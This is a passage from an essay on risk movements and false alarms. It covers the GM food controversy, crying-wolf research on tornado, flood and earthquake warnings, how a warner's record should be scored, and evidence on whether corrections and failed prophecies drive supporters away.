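The dissenters are right that one GM plant being safe does not prove that another is. For this reason, the reviews' conclusion covers only approved foods. But the dissenters have not shown that any approved food has harmed people. The European trial was publicly funded and included sprayed maize, so it avoided two of their main complaints.

### The field trials that found effects on wildlife

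The British government paid for a large experiment on herbicide-tolerant crops between 2000 and 2002. For each of three crops, scientists split about 60 fields in half and sowed one side with an ordinary variety and the other with a GM one. The farmer used different weedkillers on each side. *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (Hawes, Haughton and colleagues, 2003) reported that weeds in GM beet and oilseed rape had a third to a sixth of the mass found on the conventional side, and dropped correspondingly fewer seeds. This matters because insects and farmland birds feed on weeds.

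Maize gave the opposite result. Late in the season, the GM half had 82 percent more weeds by mass. But *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity* points out that conventional farmers were using atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU later banned, so ordinary maize supported unusually little wildlife. Times Higher Education's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (2003) reported that the experiment had not settled whether GM crops were better or worse for the environment.

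The weedkillers caused these differences, and the inserted genes only allowed farmers to spray them on the crops. Supporters of GM crops therefore objected when campaigners called the results proof that genetic modification harms nature. The objection is correct about biology but matters less for policy, because farmers buy herbicide-tolerant seed so they can spray the crop. In March 2004 the government said it would oppose growing the beet and rape as managed in the trials. It accepted the maize with conditions, but Bayer, which owned the maize, dropped it within weeks. Campaigners, who had spent years tearing up trial crops, got some of their best evidence from these trials.

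### Restrictions that no longer needed the health claim

From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new GM products. It also passed a law requiring labels on food with GM ingredients. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. It ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals without justification, but the ruling didn't lead European farmers to plant GM crops.

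A 2015 law then made national bans easier to defend. It allowed governments to use reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects to forbid a GM crop that the EU had judged safe. Seventeen countries banned cultivation nationwide, and regions of Belgium and the United Kingdom also banned it. Farmers in the EU now grow only one GM crop, a Bt maize, and only in Spain and Portugal.

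These restrictions apply mostly to growing GM crops. The EU imports large amounts of GM soya and maize for animal feed. It has also approved NK603, the maize in Séralini's experiment, for import and food but not for cultivation. A government that believed this maize caused tumours would be unlikely to let people eat it. The law fits the objections about farming, landscape and corporate power much better than it fits the health claims, so correcting those claims gave governments little reason to repeal it.

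### Why the coalition was hard to break

Official reassurance didn't work in Britain because of two earlier events. During an epidemic of BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle, ministers told people that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that the disease had probably spread to humans. The next year, companies began using American GM soya in many processed foods, at first without labelling it, and shoppers who already distrusted the government found out only afterwards.

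In *We stand in the Luddite legacy*, O'Brien (2021) searched newspapers for British protests against GM food between 1996 and 2016 and found 131. Protesters destroyed crops at 50 of them and marched, handed out leaflets in supermarkets or blocked deliveries at the other 81. Police made 303 arrests. In July 1999 Lord Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain, and other activists cut down a trial crop in Norfolk, and a jury could not agree whether this was criminal damage. Another group tore up a non-GM maize crop by mistake that month.

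Protest counts based on newspaper reports miss small protests and cannot show that protest caused a change in policy. In *If You Plant It, They Will Come*, O'Brien (2021) found no destruction of field crops in New Zealand and only three attacks on laboratory trials, mainly because the country had few field trials to attack. New Zealand introduced a moratorium, which ended in October 2003. Campaigners failed to make it permanent and the protests collapsed, but large-scale commercial growing did not follow. Campaigners therefore probably did not need to tear up crops to succeed, although New Zealand's farmers also had an export reputation to protect.

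Farmers and retailers joined environmentalists for reasons of their own. Organic growers could lose their certification if GM pollen reached their fields, and a Scottish politician feared that GM trials would make it harder for the country's farmers to charge premium prices. One Norfolk farmer withdrew from the British trials because he thought it wrong to force the experiment on his neighbours. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands in the late 1990s. Worried customers could shop elsewhere, so supermarkets had reason to act without deciding whether the food was dangerous. Once every large chain had removed the ingredients, none had much to gain by being the first to bring them back.

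### What opponents' views rest on

In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin published a survey of more than 800 American adults on whether evidence could change opponents' minds. Sixty-four percent opposed genetic modification. Of these opponents, 71 percent, or 45 percent of everyone surveyed, agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents felt more disgust at the thought of people eating GM food. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers allowed for how people weighed risks against benefits.

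The survey probably overstates how many people would ignore good news about safety. Someone who thinks GM food is poisonous may be unable to take the idea of a harmless version seriously, and so may choose the absolute answer out of fear. Edward Royzman and colleagues argued similarly in 2020 that much of the apparent moral opposition was really about consequences. Opponents who fear poisoning might respond to better evidence if they trusted its source, but those who think genetic modification is wrong in itself would have no reason to.

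In 2019, Philip Fernbach, working with Scott, Inbar, Rozin and Nicholas Light, reported a survey of about 500 Americans who rated their own understanding of GM food and then took a true-or-false test on science and genetics. The strongest opponents rated their understanding highest and scored lowest. The researchers found a similar pattern in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

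This is good evidence against the idea that the strongest opponents are especially well informed about biology. But the test did not cover seed patents or farmland birds, so a person could fail it and still have sound reasons to object. The study also measured knowledge and opposition at the same time, so it cannot show that ignorance causes opposition. Experiments on correcting false beliefs are better suited to testing that.

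Both surveys asked the general public, whose reasons may differ from those of campaigners. Many Europeans had objections beyond health. In the EU's 2010 Eurobarometer survey of its member countries, 70 percent of people considered GM food fundamentally unnatural.

### Defections and the cost to reputation

Some prominent environmentalists changed sides. Mark Lynas, a British writer on climate change, apologized at a farming conference in Oxford in January 2013 for having torn up GM crops in the 1990s. He had been telling climate skeptics to respect the scientific consensus and had come to think he was ignoring the consensus on GM food himself. Former allies replied that the press had exaggerated his importance in the movement. Stephen Tindale, a former director of Greenpeace in Britain, later came to support GM crops too.

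These defections gave supporters of GM crops effective advocates, but they did not lead many others to leave the movement, and European law did not change in response. The movement's reputation among scientists probably suffered more. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter asking Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, especially Golden Rice. Environmental groups that ask people to trust scientists about climate change are open to Lynas's charge of inconsistency. Nobody appears to have measured whether opposing GM food reduced public trust in these groups on other subjects.

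### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. PhilRice, the public institute that developed the crop for the Philippines, says on its *Malusog Rice* page that the inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, donated the technology to poor farmers. The objection to corporate control is therefore weaker for Golden Rice than for most GM crops, although opponents still worry that the rice would open the way to commercial ones.

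The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in July 2021. Greenpeace Southeast Asia and Masipag, a group of farmers and scientists, challenged the approval in court, according to the journalist Jane Bautista. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit because it saw no "full scientific certainty" about the rice's effects. No new food could meet that standard if a court applied it literally. The movement could therefore win by pointing to uncertainty, without proving that the rice was dangerous. PAN Asia Pacific welcomed the decision in *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines ‘inspiring’* and called for ecological farming in place of "profit-driven" technologies.

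It is unclear how much harm the opposition did. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade's delay of Golden Rice in India had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life. Their figure assumes that the rice could have been ready and people would have eaten it. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that poor results in the field had delayed the crop more than activists had. That was a reasonable defence of the activists at the time, but it does not explain the delay since the Philippines approved a variety in 2021. Vitamin A supplements and fortified foods can also prevent some of the same deaths, so the harm from the ban depends on how many children those programmes miss.

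PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the ban was still in force in December 2025, and the court does not appear to have ruled since. Meanwhile, Filipino farmers grow GM maize on 741,000 hectares. In April 2026 the government approved a different GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, and an industry association had just held a seminar for Philippine judges.

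### Europe's new rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without adding a gene from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the strict GM rules applied to plants made this way. A regulation adopted on 17 June 2026 relaxes the rules for these plants. It came into force on 16 July, but its main provisions will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

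The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that the regulation divides plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a small number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They are exempt from most GM rules, though seed bags must carry a label. Plants with more extensive changes go into category 2. They still need a risk assessment and labels, and governments can ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

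Opponents kept some of the restrictions they wanted. A plant edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce an insecticide cannot enter category 1, even if a breeder could have made the same change. These two traits are at the centre of the wildlife dispute. Crops with genes from unrelated species, which campaigners fought in the 1990s, also stay under the old law, because the EU has made an exception only for a newer technique. Campaign groups nevertheless call the change a backdoor deregulation of GM food, and AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) predicts further political and market resistance.

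## Do false alarms make people stop listening?

People who issue warnings often fear the crying-wolf effect, but it is hard to measure after a single event such as Y2K. Most of the research is about storms, floods and earthquakes, because authorities warn of these often enough for researchers to compare responses. Laboratory experiments usually find the effect, but studies of real disasters have produced conflicting results about whether it exists and how large it is.

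### Electric shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published the best-known early experiments on false alarms in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Their bodies showed fewer signs of fear the second time. A single false alarm can make a threat less frightening, but people who are less afraid may still evacuate when told to.

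In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) measured decisions instead. Several hundred students played road managers who chose each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and an unsalted road that froze cost $5,000, so salting paid off whenever the chance of frost was 20 percent or more. A computer advised some students to salt once the chance of frost reached 10 percent, and others only once it reached 20, 30 or 40 percent.

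The computer that recommended salt most often did so on 56 of 60 nights, and on 38 of them the roads did not freeze. Students who received its advice made worse decisions than the others and rated their trust at 2.3 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 in the other groups. But reducing false alarms from 64 to 60 percent of the recommendations made no significant difference. The first computer's rate was only slightly higher, at 68 percent, so the main problem may have been that people learn very little from a recommendation they get almost every night.

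In an earlier version of the game, nearly 60 percent of the recommendations were false alarms, and students followed the advice for an average of three nights before giving up. The researchers tried explaining that the penalty for ice was large enough to make many wasted nights worthwhile, but this didn't change students' trust or decisions. Telling students the chance of frost along with the advice worked better.

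People seem more patient with false alarms before they have experienced any. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, asked laboratory subjects how much they would pay for warning signals of different quality. Subjects offered less for worse signals, but did not lower their offers as much as they should have. When the danger was rare, they gave too little weight to the cost of false alarms.

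### Two hurricanes and a predicted earthquake

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter began interviewing 271 shoppers in two South Carolina towns. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reported that 42 percent had left for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran. Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase does not show that the first false alarm did no harm. But 76 percent had made the same choice both times. Of the 21 percent who said they would not leave for another hurricane, only a few gave the false alarms as their reason, while more thought their home was as safe as anywhere else.

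Residents had little trust in official advice, however. Between 15 and 18 percent named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, and only 6 to 8 percent named the governor's office. Dow and Cutter thought officials had lost a lot of credibility, but they had not interviewed the same people before Bertha, so they could not show that the false alarms were responsible. Still, the finding suggests that people can stop relying on those who warn them and continue to take the danger seriously.

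The other well-known early study, by Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major, examined how a failed earthquake prediction affected the public. Iben Browning, a business consultant, predicted a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December 1990. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, but the press covered it so heavily that many people in the region became alarmed. No earthquake occurred. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) lists Atwood and Major's work among the studies that found false alarms had little influence on how people regard later warnings.

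The study of Browning's prediction is the field study closest to a risk movement's situation, because it involved one prominent prediction rather than routine alerts. But seismologists had rejected the prediction before it failed, so residents could blame Browning and still trust the experts. The result might have been different if the experts had made the prediction themselves.

### Tornadoes and floods

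Studies of tornadoes give more support to the fable. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It calculated each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes were expected to kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal. The result held when the ratio was measured over different areas and periods.

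These are large effects on the outcome that matters most, but casualty figures do not show who heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis did not account for, such as how easily people can see a tornado coming.

Trainor and colleagues studied behaviour directly, telephoning 804 people between 2008 and 2010, most of them within a few weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county. In counties where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that people had done anything to protect themselves were about 18 percent lower, and the odds that they had taken shelter rather than done nothing were about 39 percent lower. Only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part, and the researchers urged caution.

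In the same survey, 65 percent of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although about three-quarters of American tornado warnings in the preceding five years had been false alarms. People's ratings did not depend on the actual false alarm ratio in their county, and did not predict what they did. People may get used to sirens without keeping count, or the counties with high ratios may have had something else in common that made people less likely to shelter.

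Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, compared flood-warning records from the Japanese island of Kyushu with a survey of 997 residents. Again, residents' impressions of how often false alarms occurred were not significantly related to the actual false-alarm ratio. But this time, people who thought false alarms were frequent were less likely to evacuate. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties*, used public data on Japan's 2018 floods and concluded that frequent false alarms and missed floods had probably made the damage worse.

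The tornado and flood studies make it hard to maintain that the crying-wolf effect is a myth, as some disaster researchers used to call it, but the disagreement isn't settled. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Building the evidence on effective early warning systems* says that nobody has yet combined all the results and that its own systematic review is under way.

### Why real people are more patient than the villagers

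The villagers in the fable had no source of information except a boy who lied to them, but most people who receive a hurricane warning can check it. They can follow the storm on television for days and see it hit someone else. In one series of experiments, most participants ignored many alarms when at least half were false, but they ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was real.

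A good explanation for a false alarm probably helps keep people listening. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that did not come true. Another 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and a few of these said the forecasters had lied. In a study of earthquake alerts, most respondents on the American west coast said they would tolerate errors but wanted a quick explanation.

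On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent its first public alert, to more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, including some outside the alert area, for *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (2026). Most still wanted the warnings and intended to follow them. Respondents were less forgiving of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, even after a year in which missile alerts had come almost daily.

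A near miss can make people more careful or less careful. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm that raised waves about 10 metres high at one buoy off New Zealand. Flooding and damage on land also depended on the tide and the shape of the coast, so a household on a sheltered stretch could easily have thought the forecasters were wrong, even though the storm was extreme. Catherine Tinsley and Robin Dillon, who study decisions and risk at Georgetown University's business school, found that people take more care after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, and less if they see it as proof that they can cope.

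The studies mostly suggest that false alarms do more harm with tornadoes than with hurricanes, even though hurricane warnings can take much more effort to obey. Residents of Hilton Head, an island with one road out, got stuck in a large traffic jam during the evacuation for Hurricane Bertha, while sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour. The effort of obeying should still matter, but it doesn't seem to be the main influence. Tornado warnings are more often false and harder to check, which may outweigh the smaller effort they require.

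Repeated warnings can wear people down even when the danger is obvious. The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) describes a study in which researchers tracked 17 million phones through more than 3,000 air-raid alerts and asked how the government should respond as "alert fatigue" set in. In Carnation, Washington, dam-failure sirens gave eight false alarms in four years. One resident told Nautilus that if the siren sounded now, she would wait and try to find out whether it was real.

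Trust in the source may make people more forgiving of false alarms. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. Trust may have led them to overlook mistakes, but they may also have trusted the forecasters because they remembered few mistakes. In Kyushu, false alarms discouraged evacuation less among people who felt pleased or relieved when no flood came. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that officials encourage people to treat a false alarm as an evacuation drill.

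Failing to warn can also bring lasting criticism, as it did at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts those failures with the 1976 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière, which people later judged justified although no major eruption followed.

### How often should a good warner be wrong?

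Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argues on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet that people should expect many false alarms from anyone who warns sensibly. In the story of the boy who cried wolf, if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, then answering up to 99 false alarms is worth it to stop one real attack. Grace worries that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet because they think a movement gets only one chance to raise the alarm.

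The argument needs an adjustment if false alarms reduce later compliance. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out how a forecaster should allow for this. Suppose evacuating costs a household $1,000 and being caught in a flood costs it $10,000. Evacuation is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 10 percent. Over several years the town faces twenty storms with a 12 percent chance of flooding and five with a 60 percent chance. A household that heeds every warning can expect to save:

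20 × (0.12 × $10,000 − $1,000) + 5 × (0.60 × $10,000 − $1,000) = $4,000 + $25,000 = $29,000

If the forecaster warns of all 25 storms and people obey 70 percent of the time, the average saving is $20,300. If the forecaster warns only of the five worst and people obey 90 percent of the time, the average saving is $22,500. The forecaster should skip some worthwhile warnings if warning less often raises compliance that much. LeClerc and Joslyn tested a modest change of this sort and found no significant improvement in compliance. Grace's case for frequent warnings is therefore strongest where extra false alarms barely reduce compliance and the harm is very large compared with the cost of a precaution.

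### What a listener should learn when nothing happens

Suppose someone warns of ten independent dangers and gives each a 10 percent chance. If those numbers are exactly right, the chance that all ten pass quietly is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

More than a third of perfectly accurate warners would therefore have a record of ten alarms and no disasters. Someone who dismisses the warner after ten quiet outcomes is making a mistake, and so is someone who learns nothing from them. A rival who put each danger at 1 percent would have expected ten quiet outcomes with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. A listener who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now update:

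odds on the warner = 1 × (0.90 / 0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

Odds of 0.39 to 1 are a probability of about 28 percent. How fast a warner should lose credibility depends heavily on how confident the warnings were. The table shows the probability the listener should give to the warner being right, if the listener starts at 50 percent and the rival is the same.

| Quiet outcomes | Warner said 2% each | Warner said 10% each | Warner said 50% each |
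|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% | 34% |
| 5 | 49% | 38% | 3% |
| 10 | 47% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 45% | 13% | Under 0.01% |

A disaster shifts the odds much more than a quiet outcome does. If a danger that the warner gave a 10 percent chance occurs, the odds favoring the warner over the rival rise tenfold, because the rival gave it only 1 percent. That offsets the effect of about 24 quiet outcomes.

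The calculation assumes that the dangers are independent, but the dangers one movement warns about often are not. If all ten warnings depend on the same theory, they may come true or fail together. In the extreme case, ten quiet outcomes count as only one, and the listener's confidence should fall from 50 to about 48 percent, though a warner who mentions the connection only after the tenth quiet outcome is making an excuse.

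### Scoring a warner's record

Grace proposes collecting detailed records of a person's or movement's predictions and scoring them instead of ridiculing them. Grace acknowledges that, without scoring, low probabilities could excuse any number of failed alarms. Forecasters already have suitable methods, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

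If all ten dangers pass quietly, the rival who said 1 percent beats the warner who said 10 percent, with an average squared error of 0.0001 against 0.01. If one of the ten comes true, the warner wins narrowly, with 0.090 against 0.098. Because a single event can reverse the ranking, a short record is weak evidence of who is right. If the warner is right, a listener would need about 20 warnings, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the warner's favour. If the rival is right, reaching the same odds in the rival's favour would take about 40. Few movements issue that many separate warnings with probabilities attached.

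The record also has to be fair. Many warnings use "could" without giving a probability or date, so the compiler has to guess what the speaker meant. A hostile compiler can pick the movement's most excitable members, and a friendly one can leave them out. A better record would include every forecast made in certain publications over a fixed period, along with forecasts by the movement's critics, who can also be wrong when they say there is no danger.

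The preparedness paradox also makes warnings harder to score. When the predicted harm doesn't happen, the reason may be that people heeded the warning, as some argue about Y2K. A warner can reduce this problem by forecasting both what will happen if people act and what will happen if they don't, although only the forecast that matches what people did can be scored.

None of this works for the final outcome of an extinction warning, because nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true. Suppose one forecaster gives humanity a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and another gives it 1 percent. Whichever forecast was better, anyone alive to compare them afterward would have seen ten years without extinction.

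Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence against the warner. Some argue that it isn't, because survivors were bound to observe survival whichever forecast was right. Others reply with John Leslie's example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By that reasoning, survival does favour the rival's forecast, though one quiet decade would lower the probability that the warner is right only from 50 to 48 percent.

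The earlier steps of the argument can be checked before the predicted catastrophe. Sagan and Turco's claim that smoke from oil fires would reach the stratosphere was one such step, and it was proved wrong within months, without a nuclear war. Someone warning about AI could similarly forecast what systems will be able to do by a certain year, or how they will behave in a specified test. These forecasts are only useful if the person warning and the critics expect different results. If both expect the next system to be more capable, its arrival does not help decide which side is right.

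### How far the weather evidence carries over

Weather studies measure whether people take shelter or leave home, but a risk movement usually wants people to support a law. Someone might go down to the basement at every siren and still vote against paying for the sirens. Sheltering takes an hour, while a ban or a moratorium can cost an industry years of income. That gives some people a strong reason to keep reminding the public of a false alarm, as the Australian think tank did with Y2K, whereas nobody has much to gain from bringing up a tornado that did not come.

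The Israeli survey is another reason for caution. People judged false alarms about earthquakes and missiles differently, even though both concerned sudden physical danger, and their attitudes to warnings about a new technology could differ much more. Trainor and colleagues also left open how long the effect of a false alarm lasts. The next tornado warning may come within weeks, but a movement's next major warning may come years later and reach people who never heard the first.

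Some of the findings probably do carry over, because they concern how people judge a source of information. People learn little from a warning that is always on, whatever it is about. They are also more forgiving of a false alarm when they think there was a good reason for it. The field studies give little support to the belief that one false alarm is enough to destroy a warner's credibility, since the clearest effects come from places where false alarms are routine.

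The greatest difference is that people can check a weather warning for themselves. South Carolinians who put little faith in the governor's advice could still watch the hurricane approach on the Weather Channel. Nobody can watch a danger that has never occurred, so someone who stops trusting the people warning about it may have to judge it mostly by what they think of the warning's critics and defenders. A false alarm could therefore harm a risk movement more than it harms a weather service, although no study appears to have measured this.

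## Do supporters leave when a claim is corrected?

Someone who learns that a movement's factual claim was wrong can stop believing the claim and still support the movement. How people react probably depends on how involved they are. Members give a movement their time and money, and may have built friendships or careers around it. The general public mostly contributes votes and poll responses. Officials and experts are far fewer, but a movement needs officials to adopt its measures and experts to vouch for its evidence. Researchers have mostly tested corrections on the general public.

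### Fact-checks in the 2016 election

Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, reported in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*. In the first, about 4,200 people each read one of five articles. A control group read about birdwatching. The other four articles were versions of a news story about Donald Trump's convention speech, which had suggested that crime was rising sharply. One version left the claim uncorrected, and another added FBI statistics showing a long fall in violent crime. In the other two, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejected the statistics, and in one of these he also said that nobody should trust the FBI.

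Participants then rated how crime had changed on a five-point scale, with higher numbers for a larger increase. These are the averages for Trump supporters in one of the two samples:

| Article | Belief about crime |
|---|---|
| Birdwatching, or Trump's claim alone | 4.17 |
| Claim and fact-check | 3.31 |
| Claim, fact-check and Manafort's denial | 3.62 |
| Claim, fact-check, denial and attack on the FBI | 3.65 |

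The correction worked on Trump's supporters, who had the most reason to resist it, and Manafort's reply seems to have undone only about a third of the effect. Their opinion of Trump did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but the fact-check may still have lowered it. In the larger sample, supporters who read the fact-check rated him 0.21 points lower on a five-point scale than those who read only his claim, with a standard error of 0.13, so the real effect could be anywhere from about zero to nearly half a point.

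Trump supporters rated the accuracy of federal crime figures at 3.0 out of 4 after reading his claim alone, but at 2.7 when the article used the figures to contradict him. People can evidently accept a correction and still trust its source less.

In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 1,546 people to watch the first presidential debate and questioned them as soon as it ended. Half of those who responded read that unemployment had fallen in Michigan and Ohio, contrary to the impression Trump had given. Trump supporters who read this moved 0.54 points towards the truth on a five-point scale. Five days later, they were slightly less likely than other Trump supporters to say that he had won the debate, but just as likely to plan to vote for him.

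It is harder for a correction to reduce support in an election, because abandoning one candidate helps the other, whereas someone who loses faith in a risk movement can simply stop paying attention. The researchers also corrected only one statement in each experiment and thought that a series of corrections might have a larger effect. Few people had probably chosen Trump because of unemployment in Ohio, so his supporters could accept a correction about it without changing sides, just as the resident who wants a flood wall to keep builders off the meadow can accept new flood tables and still want the wall.

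### Corrections about policy

Opinions about policy sometimes change more. Stagnaro and Amsalem, in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025), studied 1,011 people's views on gun control. They gave some participants a large set of facts, both for and against their existing opinions, and a small reward for learning them. These participants' views became more moderate, and the change was still visible a month later. Few people would study both sides of a dispute this carefully without a reward, so an ordinary correction would probably have a smaller effect.

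*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) contrasts classic studies, which held that people reason their way back to the conclusion they prefer, with recent work in which people usually shift their beliefs toward the evidence. Its own result concerns belief in the honesty of elections, which is a more factual matter than support for a policy.

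Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported in 2019 that, in seven experiments over eleven years, telling people the true figure made their estimates more accurate but did little to change their attitudes toward immigration.

One explanation is that people had not based their attitude on the number. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* supports this explanation in the case of hostility between American political parties. In experiments with 2,846 people, changing what participants believed about the other party had no consistent effect on hostility. These beliefs also fluctuated over time, which suggests that people held them too loosely for them to be an important cause of the hostility. Many opponents of GM food also told researchers that they would want a ban whatever the risks.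 Supporters may have picked up the facts they quote after forming their attitude, as a justification for it.

### The dispute over science corrections

Researchers disagree about how well corrections change beliefs about science, which is a separate question from whether supporters leave. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 245 results from 75 studies, Chan and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26) and concluded that attempts to debunk false science claims had, on average, failed.

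Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that this average combined answers to two different questions. Suppose people who never heard a false claim rate its truth at 3 out of 10, those who heard it rate it at 7, and those who heard both the claim and a correction rate it at 4. Some studies compare the last two groups and measure how much the correction helped:

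7 − 4 = 3

Others compare corrected people with those who never heard the claim and measure how much of the false belief remains:

4 − 3 = 1

The correction removed three-quarters of the damage. Averaging its help (3) with the leftover belief (−1) gives only 1, which understates the correction's effect.

In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín answered that combining the results gave them the most data for their stated aim, studying when corrections work better or worse. This is a reasonable defence of comparing those conditions, but not of the average effect. In *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), Simmons advises readers not to take any meta-analytic average at face value, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. Butler and colleagues have the better argument about the average, so the 2023 result is poor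 evidence that people ignore scientific corrections. But even if corrections had a larger effect on beliefs, that would not show that people abandon a cause.

### The flood of December 1954

Members are harder to study because researchers are rarely present when a movement's central claim fails. For decades the standard evidence was *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. According to the messages, a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue believers the day before. One follower, Charles Laughead, lost his job as a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre for promoting her teachings. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending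 to believe.

No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had cancelled the flood. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, followers who had been turning reporters away then began calling newspapers themselves. The book concludes that people can believe more firmly and recruit harder after a prophecy fails. It predicts this only when people hold a belief deeply, have made sacrifices for it that they cannot easily undo, and have other believers to support them. The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believers must recognize that events have done so.

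Festinger attributed the behaviour to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Laughead could not undo the loss of his job, so admitting that he had lost it for nothing would have been painful. Winning converts would make the belief seem more reasonable.

### What the researchers' notes revealed

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, examined Festinger's papers after a University of Michigan archive unsealed them. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), he argues that the group recruited actively before the prophesied date and fell apart after it. A magazine printed Laughead's announcements of the prophecy in September and October, and the group planned a book.

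The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently depending on the date. When a salesman of cemetery plots called in early December, Martin and a follower explained the prophecy to him for over an hour, but the book treats this as part of a quiet period. An Air Force sergeant who called on 18 December heard about the prophecy for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as vigorous recruiting.

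More seriously, the psychologists helped produce the behaviour they described. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and regarded him as a spiritual authority. After the saucers failed to come, Riecken told Laughead that his own faith was weakening and asked for help. Laughead replied with a speech, saying, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back indoors and said his doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

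An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of organized recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a spaceship to pick her up. Her followers' 24 volumes of her later teachings contain no defense of the prophecy.

Kelly's evidence of interference is strong because it comes from the researchers' own notes, but what the members went on believing is less certain. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife, Lillian, formally gave up the prophecy, and both continued to study messages from space with Martin. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Kelly pays too little attention to how their belief in UFOs deepened. Kelly argues in the paper that only belief in the failed prophecy counts, because the psychologists set that standard themselves. That is a fair test of the psychologists' book, but members can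 drop a prediction and leave a group while keeping the outlook that made the prediction plausible.

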